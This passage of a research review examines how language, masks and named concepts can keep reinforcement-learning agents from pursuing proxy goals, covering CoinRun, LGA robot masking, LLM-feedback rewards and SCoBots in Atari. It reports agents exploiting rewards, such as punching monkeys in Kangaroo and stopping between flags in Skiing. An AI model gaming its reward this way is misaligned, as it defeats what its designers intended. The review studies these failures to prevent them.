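Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, repeated the confounded experiment with agents that never learned from reward. These agents watched an expert and learned to predict its actions and, as an extra task, the explanations. They too later chose according to the feature in their explanations, so the effect doesn't depend on trial and error. The replication is useful but not independent, because several researchers worked on both papers and the environment was the same. Nobody outside the group seems to have published a repeat of the confounded test.

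The 2023 paper also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a text version of the odd-one-out problem. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the relevant dimension was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model then had to run experiments in a new game where the third dimension was relevant. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and most reliably with both. This language was in the prompt while the model acted, and the model added its own explanations as it went. The result therefore supports using written reasoning at run time, which is a different mechanism from shaping a network during training.

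### Predicting explanations and reading them

Lampinen and colleagues found that, on the ordinary odd-one-out task, agents that received explanations as input did no better than agents that had none. Agents that both received and predicted explanations did worse than agents that only predicted them.

An agent can ignore a sentence it receives as input without being penalized. If it has to predict the sentence instead, its loss stays high until it does so, and training keeps pushing the network to represent whatever the sentence describes. If the sentence is both an input and the prediction target, the network can copy it to the output without looking at the objects. An agent with no prior knowledge of language can learn what to do with the words it reads only from reward. A reward explanation also arrives after the agent has made its choice, too late to help in that room.

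This comparison leaves open the possibility that instructions are useful as inputs. Unlike "This is a red triangle", "Go to the red triangle" specifies what the agent should do, and an agent rewarded only for obeying that instruction has a reason to attend to it.

A recent robot experiment makes the advantage of prediction look less general. In *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies partly on recordings of people adjusting a bottle. A language model wrote an explanation of the physical causes in each recording, such as what triggers a movement and how the object responds. The researchers supplied these explanations in several ways and measured success on the bottle task over 100 attempts.

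| Use of the explanations in training | Success |
|---|---|
| None, with the same recordings | 79% |
| As an input to the policy | 71% |
| As words to predict | 74% |
| As a target for the network's internal numbers, one per recording | 85% |
| As a target for the network's internal numbers, one per phase of the movement | 90% |

In the last two rows, training pulled the network's representation of each action towards a numerical encoding of the explanation, and the researchers discarded the part that did this before the robot acted. Reading the explanation again seemed to do more harm than good, and so did predicting its words, the method closest to the explanation head. With 100 attempts each, a five-point gap could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that word prediction brought no visible gain. Only the best method, which beat training without explanations by 11 points, stands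 out clearly.

The content of the target mattered here too, since success fell to 58% when the researchers used the plain task instruction as the target instead of an explanation. A single instruction for the whole movement gives the network little to learn about the movement's individual parts. The version with one target per phase also did best on two tasks that the explanations did not cover. It reached 54% at shaking a bottle and 26% at moving a can to a pot, compared with 45% and 20% for the same recordings without explanations.

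### Which explanations helped

In the odd-one-out experiments, predicting sentences drawn at random from all possible rooms gave no benefit, which is evidence against the idea that predicting any structured text makes networks learn better. Sentences that were true of the current room but unrelated to what the agent was doing helped a little in the basic task, though learning was still much slower than with proper explanations.

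Other controls tested whether the agents had just needed more information. Reconstructing the image gives a network far more detail at every step than a short sentence does, but agents that only reconstructed images performed poorly. Agents with explanations did well even without reconstruction. The researchers also tried to teach object properties through practice. In half of the episodes, the agent received a word such as "red" and earned reward for choosing the matching object. This didn't noticeably speed up learning of the odd-one-out task, even when the two tasks had separate policy heads.

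Either kind of explanation was enough in the flat world, but the agent learned faster with both. In the 3D world, property explanations helped more, perhaps because they trained the agent to remember objects that had gone out of view.

Agents needed reward explanations to succeed at a harder task in which they had to discover the goal for themselves. Each episode had four rooms, and the same hidden dimension determined which object earned reward in all of them. In the first three rooms, the agent had a magic wand that could change one object's colour, shape or texture. For example, it could make an object unique in shape, choose it, and learn from the reward whether shape was the hidden dimension. In the fourth room, the agent had no wand, a different object was unique in each dimension, and the reward was ten times larger. Agents that predicted explanations chose correctly in this final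 room 96.9% of the time when experiments were easy and 90.5% when they were hard. Agents without explanations did so about 24% of the time in both cases.

This suggests a second way explanations could help with confounded goals. An agent that has learned to experiment can test the features separately when it meets a new situation. But it needs some feedback to do so, and the CoinRun agents in the earlier tests had no reason to go back and check whether the coin mattered.

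All these controls measured how well agents learned a task. None was run in the confounded experiment, for example with random sentences or image reconstruction alone. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern in that experiment, but the evidence for it comes from tasks where the reward did identify the right answer.

### Human descriptions and lists of coordinates

The sentences in these experiments came from templates, so it is unclear whether the words themselves cause the effect. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) compared human descriptions, templated descriptions and computer programs as prediction targets for an agent.

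The researchers began by collecting patterns that people find natural. Each of 272 participants saw 4 by 4 boards of red and white tiles with one tile covered, and guessed its colour, assuming that "a very simple rule" had produced the board. Each guess went into the board that the next participant saw. After many rounds, the boards came to reflect people's expectations, with lines, blocks and letter-like shapes. To make control boards, the researchers trained a small neural network to fill in covered tiles on these boards, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then used the network to generate new boards by the same procedure. The control boards had similar statistics, such as the number of red tiles, but were made without human guesses.

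An agent then played a game on boards it hadn't seen. Each game started with one red tile showing, and the agent had to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. The score was the number of white tiles uncovered, compared with a simple strategy of trying random neighbours of known red tiles. People did better on the human boards than on the control boards. An ordinary agent did better on the control boards, though it had trained only on human boards.

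Other agents had to predict a numerical encoding of a description of the hidden board as they played. The human descriptions came from participants asked to describe each board well enough for someone else to reproduce it. The templated ones listed the row and column of every red tile. The programs came from DreamCoder, a system that writes short programs to draw each board by moving a pen around the grid. One version of DreamCoder could use only basic commands, while the other also built a library of new commands from sequences that recurred in many programs.

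| What the agent learned to predict | Where it performed better |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Control boards (p < 0.0001) |
| The full board, tile by tile | No significant difference (p = 0.252) |
| Templated descriptions | Control boards (p = 0.0016) |
| Human descriptions | Human boards (p < 0.0001) |
| Programs with basic commands only | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Programs with a learned library | Human boards (p < 0.0001) |

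The researchers trained 15 agents for each row. The p-values indicate how surprising a difference would be if it were due to chance, not how large it is. Agents that predicted human descriptions scored highest on the human boards but worse than the ordinary agent on the control boards (p = 0.021), so the descriptions had changed what the agents expected to find and hadn't simply made them better players.

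Programs written with a learned library produced the human pattern even though they contained no English, while the templated English descriptions did not, despite specifying every board completely. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the important factor is abstraction, the use of concepts that make a description shorter. A person can write "U shape" in place of seven pairs of coordinates, and DreamCoder's library came to include a command for the same figure. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder had a library, and this correlation was significantly weaker without one.

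The choice of encoder may explain part of this. The sentences were encoded by RoBERTa, a language model trained on ordinary text, which may represent "U shape" much better than a list of rows and columns. The templated descriptions improved the agents' play on both kinds of board, so their encodings carried some information, but perhaps less than the descriptions themselves. The program results don't depend on RoBERTa, so they are better evidence for abstraction.

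Templates worked for the odd-one-out agents because the designers had built the right abstraction into them. "Uniquely horizontal-striped" describes a relation between one object and all the others and leaves out everything else about the room. A template that listed each object's pixels would have been just as accurate but probably useless. Kumar and colleagues similarly suggest that templated text with suitable abstractions might work for their own task, but that someone would have to think of the abstractions first.

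The tile game doesn't test for misgeneralized goals. Every agent was trying to find red tiles, and the descriptions changed its guesses about where they would be. The experiment supports the claim that predicting language can shift a network's bias. Only the odd-one-out experiment, which is confounded, shows such a shift changing which objects an agent pursues.

### Language that makes agents more capable

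Many other experiments have found that language helps agents learn or generalize, which is easily mistaken for evidence about goals. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) used language to encourage exploration. They give the example of an agent that must make an omelette in a large house. If it earns a bonus for every new place, it will tour the rooms, when it would do better to stay in the kitchen and try the stove. They therefore gave agents a bonus for reaching situations with new descriptions, or set them intermediate goals in words. These methods outperformed versions without language by 47% to 85% across 13 tasks. In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea using models pretrained on captioned images, so they didn't need a description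 of each situation.

In *Language Representations for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Goodger, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual numerical observations and actions with sentences. Their agents could then solve tasks with new objects, and with more objects than they had seen in training.

In all three cases, success meant performing well on the intended task, and no test distinguished the intended goal from a proxy. Better exploration would help a CoinRun agent reach the coin sooner, but the agent could still learn to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

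The recent method most similar to the explanation head has the same limitation. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict a five-line description of their position, the goal, the current subgoal, whether the last action helped, and what they were carrying. They compared these agents with ordinary ones on 60 grid-world tasks, with ten training runs each, which provides much broader evidence than three runs on one task. Predicting the descriptions improved performance on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and on 40% of those at the next level of difficulty, but the hardest tasks remained unsolved.

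In one of their controls, agents that predicted only the lines about the goal and subgoal did poorly on a task where the full description worked well, with an average return of around 0.1. Agents that predicted only their position and the effect of their actions did well. A likely reason is that the goal line stays the same throughout a task, so the explanation head can memorize it without the trunk representing anything about the scene. In the confounded odd-one-out rooms, the explained dimension was also fixed, but the word changed with each object, so the network had to use the object's shape to predict it correctly. For this method, predicting a bare statement of the goal may therefore work less well than predicting how the goal applies to the object in front of the agent.

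Robot experiments do support one part of the original claim, that an agent can learn from language and then act without it. Li and colleagues' policies kept their gains with no explanation at run time. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) reports that robots can keep the benefits of written reasoning without producing it as they act, if they learn from the reasoning beforehand or training leaves it out part of the time.

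### An explainer who already knows the answer

The program that wrote the odd-one-out explanations had access to the true features of every object and mentioned the dimension the experimenters had chosen. In the confounded rooms, only that choice made shape more correct than colour. The agents learned to follow whichever feature the explanations mentioned, and they would have learned to follow a proxy just as readily. For example, the agents trained with explanations of colour followed colour 95.5% of the time, which would be the wrong goal if the designers had wanted shape.

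Designers who don't know that two features coincide have no reason to mention only one of them. They might write "yellow diagonal line", and predicting that phrase would lead the network to represent both colour and shape. No group of agents in the confounded experiment predicted explanations that named two or three of the confounded features, so the experiment doesn't show what such agents would pursue. Human explainers also vary. Some participants who described tile boards used concepts such as lines and letters, while others went through the tiles one at a time.

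Supplying enough explanations is also a practical obstacle. The agents learned language from scratch and needed many repetitions of similar sentences, which a program can provide at every step but a person can't. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could annotate recordings afterwards or that pretrained models could supply descriptions, but such a model may identify the objects without identifying which of their properties matters for the task. In some fields, such as protein structure prediction, people may not have a good explanation to give.

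A network that already understands language should need far fewer examples, and researchers have found a similar effect in language models trained on written accounts of values. The evidence that explanations select a goal in agents that learn from scratch still comes from a single grid world, with four objects in a room and three features to choose from.

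## The view that a language model should choose what the agent attends to

Hiding a misleading feature from a policy guarantees that the policy won't pursue it, which predicting explanations does not. But someone has to choose what to hide, and several robotics researchers leave that choice to a pretrained language model. The model learned from ordinary text that a request for a heart is about shape, so a coincidence in the robot's training data can't distort that knowledge.

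Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*. They call the method language-guided abstraction, or LGA.

### From a sentence to a masked image

LGA starts with a task description, such as "Bring me the heart", and an image of the scene. It then takes four steps:

1. A program turns the image into a list of objects with their names, colours and positions. In simulation, the simulator provides the correct list.
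2. GPT-4 considers every type of object and every colour or texture in the environment, one at a time, and answers whether the target could have that property. For the heart, it said yes to one object type and to every colour.
3. An image editor sets the pixels of matching objects to 1 and all other pixels to 0.
4. A neural network learns to imitate a few demonstrations, with these masked images as its input.

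Training minimizes the average of

‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖²

where s is the image, ℓ is the description, f stands for the first three steps, π is the policy and a is the action in the demonstration. The policy never reads the description, so the words can affect it only through f. A red heart and a blue heart look identical in the mask, and the policy has to treat them alike.

The demonstrations show what is hard to put into words, such as how far to rotate an object, so the language model only has to identify which objects matter.

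### Red hearts, pink hearts and fruit

The simulated tests used a robot arm above a table, with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. In nine tasks the arm had to pick up an object and place it on a pallet, in two it had to rotate an object, and in two it had to sweep one object along without touching another. The descriptions ranged from "red heart" to "something to drink water out of".

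The main baseline was a network that received the full image and a numerical encoding of the description. It learned to imitate the same kind of demonstrations, plus noisy copies to make it more robust. Another baseline also received a map of where each object was. In a third comparison, 18 people, rather than GPT-4, chose the relevant features.

With 10 to 50 demonstrations, policies trained on masks succeeded more often than both networks that saw the full image. GPT-4's masks worked about as well as human ones and took people much less time (p < 0.001). However, the chosen features also determined which objects and colours appeared in the training demonstrations. A good list of features therefore improved both the data and the mask, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

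The experiment on misleading correlations is cleaner. For four of the tasks, Peng and colleagues trained policies on 50 demonstrations in which the target had only certain colours, such as red and blue. They then tested each policy on 20 scenes with either a target in a new colour, such as pink, or an added unrelated object. Policies with masks did better than the main baseline. A policy that received GPT-4's chosen features as text did worse than those with masks, probably because it still had to match the words to part of the image.

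This result is encouraging, but the test isn't deconfounded. The researchers measured only success, and a policy that fails on a pink heart may have reached for the wrong object or grasped the right one badly. A variant that received the original image alongside the mask was also robust, even though it could see all the misleading colours, so the benefit may come from pointing the policy to the target rather than from hiding everything else.

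In the experiment on ambiguous instructions, each training scene contained one candidate object, such as a tomato or an apple, so a policy could succeed by taking whatever was there and ignoring the description. The test scenes contained both objects, and the description was either familiar, such as "Bring me a tomato", or new, "Bring me a fruit". When the request is for a tomato, LGA masks out the apple, so the scene looks like one from training. LGA did better than the baseline on average across this task and two similar ones. This result is better evidence about which goal the policy follows, because the test scenes contained both objects.

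Peng and colleagues also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They gave it one demonstration of bringing fruit to a person and one of throwing away a drink. The robot then completed both tasks "consistently" with new objects, such as a water bottle in place of a soda can, though they give no success rate. Most failures occurred because the image-captioning model couldn't name an object that the system had detected.

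### A pan that the policy cannot see

The researchers listed the objects they considered correct for each task, and for "Bring me something to drink water out of" they listed bowls, pans and containers. GPT-4 kept bowls and containers but left out pans, and many people would agree with that choice.

Suppose the target in a test scene is a pan, which may be in any of four places. LGA sets its pixels to 0, so the mask is blank wherever the pan is:

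f(pan on the left) = f(pan on the right), so π(f(pan on the left)) = π(f(pan on the right)).

This is true whatever weights the policy has. If each of the four positions is equally likely and the policy has nothing to tell them apart, it can succeed in at most 25% of pan scenes. If a third of all test scenes involve a pan, its overall success rate can't exceed 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 75%, even if it handles bowls and containers perfectly.

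More demonstrations with pans won't help, because they all pair the same blank input with different movements. The squared error is smallest at the average of those movements, which for pans on the left and right is a point between them, where there may be nothing to grasp. Training can't correct the mask either, because f is not part of the network. An irrelevant colour left in the image is a smaller problem, since later data can teach the network to ignore it. To restore the pan, someone has to edit the list or give the policy the original image, which also brings back the misleading features.

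GPT-4 also kept some features that it should have removed. For "a vowel with multiple colors", its list included plain yellow, dark yellow and dark green, so a yellow A and a rainbow A become identical silhouettes and the policy can't learn which one to pick up. Besides those three, the list contained 56 of the 62 textures on the researchers' list. It included the yellow swirl but not the red one. Such inconsistencies can arise because GPT-4 considered each texture separately.

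People make this kind of mistake too. The researchers' list for "a consonant with a warm color" omits the letter T, which GPT-4 included.

### How often the choice is wrong

Hwang and colleagues measured such errors for the robot whose surroundings are described by 19 numbers. They compared the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant with the ones that mattered, using commands about a single object. For ambiguous commands such as "Stay away", they also asked GPT-5 to write a clearer command first by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path. GPT-5's suggestions included the right command 76.4% of the time.

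| Command | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Most errors left irrelevant features in the mask. But when the command was ambiguous, the mask omitted about a tenth of the relevant features, and training cannot repair these omissions if the mask deletes the omitted features from the agent's input.

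This is why Hwang and colleagues penalize changes in the reward instead of deleting numbers. The penalty they add to the training loss is

λ × the average of |r(s with one irrelevant number changed) − r(s)|

Here r is the learned reward function, s is the situation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward function still receives every number, so strong evidence from demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark. With perfect masks, both deletion and the penalty beat a model that only received the instruction as input. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, but the penalty still beat the instruction-only model.

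When two features are fully confounded in the demonstrations, even a small penalty on one can lead the agent to rely on the other. Deleting the feature instead adds little in this case, which is where language is most needed, and it makes mistakes permanent.

Removing an object can also do harm when it was correctly judged irrelevant. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) tested this on vision-language-action models (VLAs) in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*. VLAs are robot policies, built on pretrained vision-language models, that turn images and an instruction into movements. Their program takes an instruction such as "put spoon on towel" and extracts the objects to keep. One vision model then finds the distracting objects, and another paints background over them before the VLA receives the image.

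With 18 distracting objects that resembled the spoon, this raised one VLA's success from 43.0% to 77.5% over 200 attempts. Without a step that checks whether a supposed spoon looks more like a spatula, success was 65.0%. But when the task was to put a carrot on a plate, removing the other objects consistently lowered success. Song and colleagues suggest that some clutter made the scene more like those in the VLA's pretraining data, and that the painting sometimes distorted the scene.

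Other researchers have tried different ways of choosing what a robot should attend to. *PEEK* (2025) fine-tunes a vision-language model to draw the relevant regions and a suggested path onto the image. In real-world tests, this improved large VLAs and small policies by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and a policy trained only in simulation by a factor of 41.4. If that last figure is a ratio of success rates, the original policy succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. In *CIVIL* (2025), the person giving the demonstration chooses what matters by placing markers on important objects and naming them.

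*TransMASK* (2026) learns a mask from demonstrations without language. Its stated weakness is that, in small datasets, irrelevant features may correlate with the actions by chance and end up in the mask. This is the original problem again, which is why getting the mask from a source other than the demonstrations is appealing.

### Preferences that nobody stated

Unstated wishes are a problem for LGA, as they are for language agents. Someone who says "Throw away the can" may also want the robot to avoid electronics on the floor. LGA would remove a drill from the image because it has nothing to do with cans, and the policy would have no way to avoid it. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of LGA themselves in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, and add that people may find it hard or impossible to list everything they care about.

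Their solution infers preferences from changes in the person's behaviour. The program looks for two demonstrations that have the same description and the same LGA mask but clearly different movements, so something outside the mask must have mattered to the person. GPT-4 receives a list of the differences between the two scenes, suggests preferences that could explain the change, and gives each a probability. If one is much more probable than the others, the program uses it. Otherwise, it asks the person. GPT-4 then chooses the relevant features again, with the preference included in the prompt.

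The simulation experiments tested nine hidden preferences, such as picking only ripe tomatoes or sweeping food around a stove only when it is hot. Each policy had 20 demonstrations, half of them with the important feature present. The new method tended to do better than both LGA and ordinary imitation, but the difference was significant for only four of the preferences. With just five test scenes per policy, the results varied a lot.

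A study with 12 participants covered preferences that a language model can't guess, such as a favourite food. GPT-4's probabilities were more evenly spread in these cases, so the program could tell when to ask. Participants found stating a preference in a sentence much less effortful and frustrating than correcting a list of features. Policies trained with their stated preferences did significantly better than LGA policies trained without any input from the person. The researchers scored the policies using feature lists that the same participants had written by hand.

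In the demonstrations, a person steered the Spot robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. In new scenes, the robot walked across a pair of trousers and avoided a laptop, which it had never encountered in training. Designers want this kind of generalization, but the demonstrations allowed several explanations of why the person avoided the drill. Unlike a shirt, a drill is electronic, but it is also hard, heavy and easy to trip over. GPT-4 chose among these explanations using its general knowledge. If the robot had learned to avoid electronics when the person only wanted to protect its feet from hard objects, it would have avoided the laptop for the wrong reason and might have walked into a brick.

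In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the same group checked the language model's choices against demonstrations. Their program learns a reward function from the features it has so far and computes the best path under that reward. GPT-4o compares this path with the one the person demonstrated and proposes one missing feature, such as distance from the laptop. The program repeats these steps until the two paths are close enough.

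In a test where the robot had to avoid the laptop and the researchers moved it, this method scored 0.93 on a scale from the worst path (0) to the best (1). Asking GPT-4o for all the relevant features at once scored 0.54, because it tended to include many irrelevant ones. Learning from all 97 numbers scored 0.38, no better than choosing a path at random. The advantage was much smaller when the robot had to avoid a person (0.53 against 0.50). In these simulations, the program used the true features to decide when to stop, which a real robot couldn't do. The researchers accept that the method works only when the language model's predictions agree with what the person wants.

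A newer method tests the language model's choice of what to keep by measuring whether the agent still succeeds. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and improve short programs that determine what a language agent keeps from its past observations. They selected programs that shortened the agent's input while keeping its success rate close to the original. The best programs cut the input by up to 71%, with no detectable change in success (+1.7 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3).

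The agent's success is a good test of whether a program has discarded something the agent needs for its current tasks. But in CoinRun's training levels, the agent would still succeed if the program kept the direction of the end wall and discarded the position of the coin.

### Judging what the agent does

A language model can also judge the agent's behaviour instead of choosing its input. Houda Nait El Barj and Théophile Sautory took this approach in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent is a mouse that earns 10 points for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learns to go to the corner. The researchers varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear, from size 1 (a single fixed place) to size 10.

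The researchers paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps, gave GPT-4 a sample of the mouse's paths, and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer noted that the cheese and its location always went together. This warning is useful, but it is one of eight possible problems listed in the sample answer they print, and the researchers decided which to pursue.

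Next, they let the mouse run in mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 paths. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these paths and said which it preferred. It favoured whichever path came second (56% to 43%), so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model to predict the preferences:

p(path 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

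R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the two paths. Fitting it to GPT-4's answers makes it assign more reward to the kind of path that GPT-4 chooses more often. For the last third of training, the mouse returned to the original mazes, and this learned reward replaced the original one.

This did not require GPT-4 to be good at solving mazes. It solved only 10% of them, all requiring three moves or fewer, but it correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

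The learned reward improved performance in the test mazes for seven region sizes (2 to 7, and 9) and matched the original reward for three others. The largest gain was at size 4. The mouse still earned the maximum reward in the training mazes. El Barj and Sautory describe only two agents, one with each reward, so some of the gains could be due to chance.

At size 1, where the two goals were completely confounded, the learned reward brought no improvement. The reward model could penalize the mouse for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but in the original mazes the cheese was always there. The obvious remedy is to continue training in the varied mazes that GPT-4 suggested. El Barj and Sautory deliberately didn't do this, because they wanted a method for cases where designers can't change the training environment or don't have a reward function for the new one.

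## The view that named concepts let people find and remove wrong goals

Designers who can't change the training environment may still be able to read the trained policy, find what it relies on and delete anything it shouldn't use. This requires a policy built from quantities that people recognize. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced such policies for Atari games, called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots.

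SCoBots use very little language. Their concepts are named numbers, such as the vertical distance between the player and the ball, and the agent never reads or writes a sentence. The names are for people, who can read the list of concepts and remove some.

### From pixels to a decision tree

A SCoBot chooses an action in three steps, each of which receives only the output of the step before:

1. An object extractor turns the last few frames of the game into a list of objects. Each object has a category (such as "ball"), its current and previous coordinates, and properties such as size and colour.
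2. Functions written by people compute relations from this list, such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's speed.
3. A decision tree compares these numbers with thresholds and arrives at an action.

In symbols, π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s))), where ω extracts the objects, μ computes the relations and ρ is the tree. This is the earlier concept bottleneck, f(g(s)), with the concept step g split into ω and μ.

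Neural networks are easier to train with reinforcement learning than decision trees are. Delfosse and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose actions from the relations, then used the VIPER algorithm to produce a tree that imitates it. The tree replaces the network when the agent plays, so people can read the policy the agent follows. In one state of the game Skiing, for example, the agent steered right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

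The relations matter because a tree of this kind compares one number at a time with a threshold and can't subtract one coordinate from another. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. Networks that lost the relations but kept the object properties did noticeably worse in only one, since a network can compute a distance from two positions. Deleting the distance between two objects therefore doesn't stop a network from using it if the network still receives both positions, and reliably preventing that requires deleting one of the objects.

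### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. SCoBots averaged 17.2, compared with a human reference score of 14.6 and a maximum of 21. The tree chose actions by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, a problem the score did not show.

Delfosse and colleagues found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's vertical position with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions of the ball and the opponent every 10 frames. The Pearson correlation was 99.6% and the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 99.5%. An agent that lines up with the opponent is therefore nearly always lined up with the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle is the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on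 the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested the trained agents in two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent was invisible but still played. In the other, it stopped moving after returning the ball. When the opponent was invisible, both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks that had learned from pixels fell to the level of random play. The ordinary networks had apparently learned the same shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown, even though the game is one of the most familiar in the field.

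A common way to inspect such networks is an importance map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the network's decision. For the ordinary Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. These maps show which pixels matter but not how the network uses them, so they look much the same whether the agent is aiming past the opponent, as a good player might, or copying it. A line in a decision tree that compares the heights of the two paddles is much harder to misread.

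The Pong agent less clearly had a misgeneralized goal than the CoinRun agent did. The CoinRun agent ran skilfully to the wrong place, whereas an agent that plays at random once its opponent disappears has lost a skill. The version with the motionless opponent is a better test, because an agent whose goal is to line up with the opponent could still do that, and would hold its paddle level with the opponent's while the ball went past. A drop in score doesn't establish that this happened, because an agent moving its paddle aimlessly would also lose. It is safest to say that the agent had learned a shortcut to the intended goal, and the remedy is the same whether or not its goal had misgeneralized.

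### Deleting the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

The second result follows from the first, because a policy that never receives the opponent's position acts identically in both versions. LGA's robot couldn't find a pan because its input also left out an object, but here the missing object is one the agent should ignore. The experiment was needed to show that an agent can win without seeing its opponent, which it does by hitting steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching.

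The first agents still learned to follow the opponent, even though all the information they used passed through the bottleneck's named concepts, because the opponent's position was one of those concepts. The bottleneck made this shortcut visible and easy to delete, but a person had to recognize it as a mistake, which required knowing that a Pong player should track the ball and can do without the opponent's position. Most people know this about Pong, but someone reading a policy that chooses insulin doses might not know which of two correlated measurements should matter.

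People can also remove too many concepts. The researchers chose a reduced list of concepts for each game. In Boxing, agents with the reduced list scored 69.0, compared with 97.1 for agents with all the concepts. The reduced list left out previous positions, speed and velocity, so those agents could see where their opponent was but not which way it was moving. This may explain the lower score, though the researchers didn't test it.

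A second remedy is to use named concepts in the reward. In another Pong experiment, the researchers gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. These agents didn't rely on the opponent either. They also had more frequent successes to learn from, since a beginner with this reward hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with about every 2,230 for a random player. This remedy leaves all the concepts in place, but someone must still know that the ball is what matters.

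### When the reward was wrong

Kangaroo, which Delfosse and colleagues present alongside Pong, differs from it because the fault is in the reward, as it was with the simulated claw that hovered in front of the ball. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The agents learned what their training rewarded, so no deconfounded test would reveal a gap between the two.

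Deleting a concept wouldn't fix this, so the researchers added a reward for moving left or right, depending on the floor, and for moving upwards. With that reward, the agents completed the level every time. Neither the ordinary networks nor the SCoBots without guidance completed it.

| Game | Random play | Ordinary network | SCoBot without guidance | SCoBot with guidance | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
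| Pong | −20.7 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

"Guidance" here means a reduced list of concepts, plus extra rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing. The scores don't reliably show whether an agent is doing what people want. In Pong, agents that followed the opponent scored about as well as agents that couldn't see the opponent, and in Kangaroo the unguided SCoBots came close to the human score without rescuing the joey.

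The Skiing experiment shows that a reward built from named concepts can also be wrong. The agent should ski between pairs of flags as fast as it can, but it learns how many pairs it passed only at the end of a run. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the two nearest flags. The agent learned to stop between them, which the researchers had not foreseen even though every term in the reward had a clear name. Adding a reward for speed fixed the problem.

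### How far the Pong result extends

The evidence comes from nine Atari games, with three training runs for each type of agent. The object extractor was close to perfect because it read positions from the game's memory instead of inferring them from the image. To test the effect of errors, the researchers made the extractor miss 5% of objects and added random noise with a standard deviation of three pixels to the reported positions. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. They ran this test on the neural networks that use the concepts, not on the decision trees, so it doesn't establish that a tree would remain accurate or readable with a noisy extractor.

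The concepts were also well suited to these games. Distances and speeds describe Pong almost completely, but a list of objects and distances doesn't capture the maze that the agent has to find its way through in Ms. Pac-Man. Delfosse and colleagues accept that such games need other concepts.

A broader test by an overlapping group of researchers gives some idea of how often agents learn shortcuts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed Atari games in ways that should make them no harder, and usually easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they made all the cars stand still. Over about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent did worse than in the original games. SCoBots had the smallest drop overall, about 20%. More than 120 people also each practised one of 15 games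 and then tried a variation of it, and human scores rose in 13 of the games.

The SCoBots' drop was below 30% in nine of those 15 games. Changing the colours had very little effect on agents that receive objects instead of pixels, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing a game in terms of objects helps but isn't enough. They interpret the drops as evidence of misaligned policies. When a change makes the game easier, added difficulty can't explain the drop, but the agent may have failed because it had never seen a stationary car, for example, rather than because it had learned a particular wrong goal.

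### When other concepts take over

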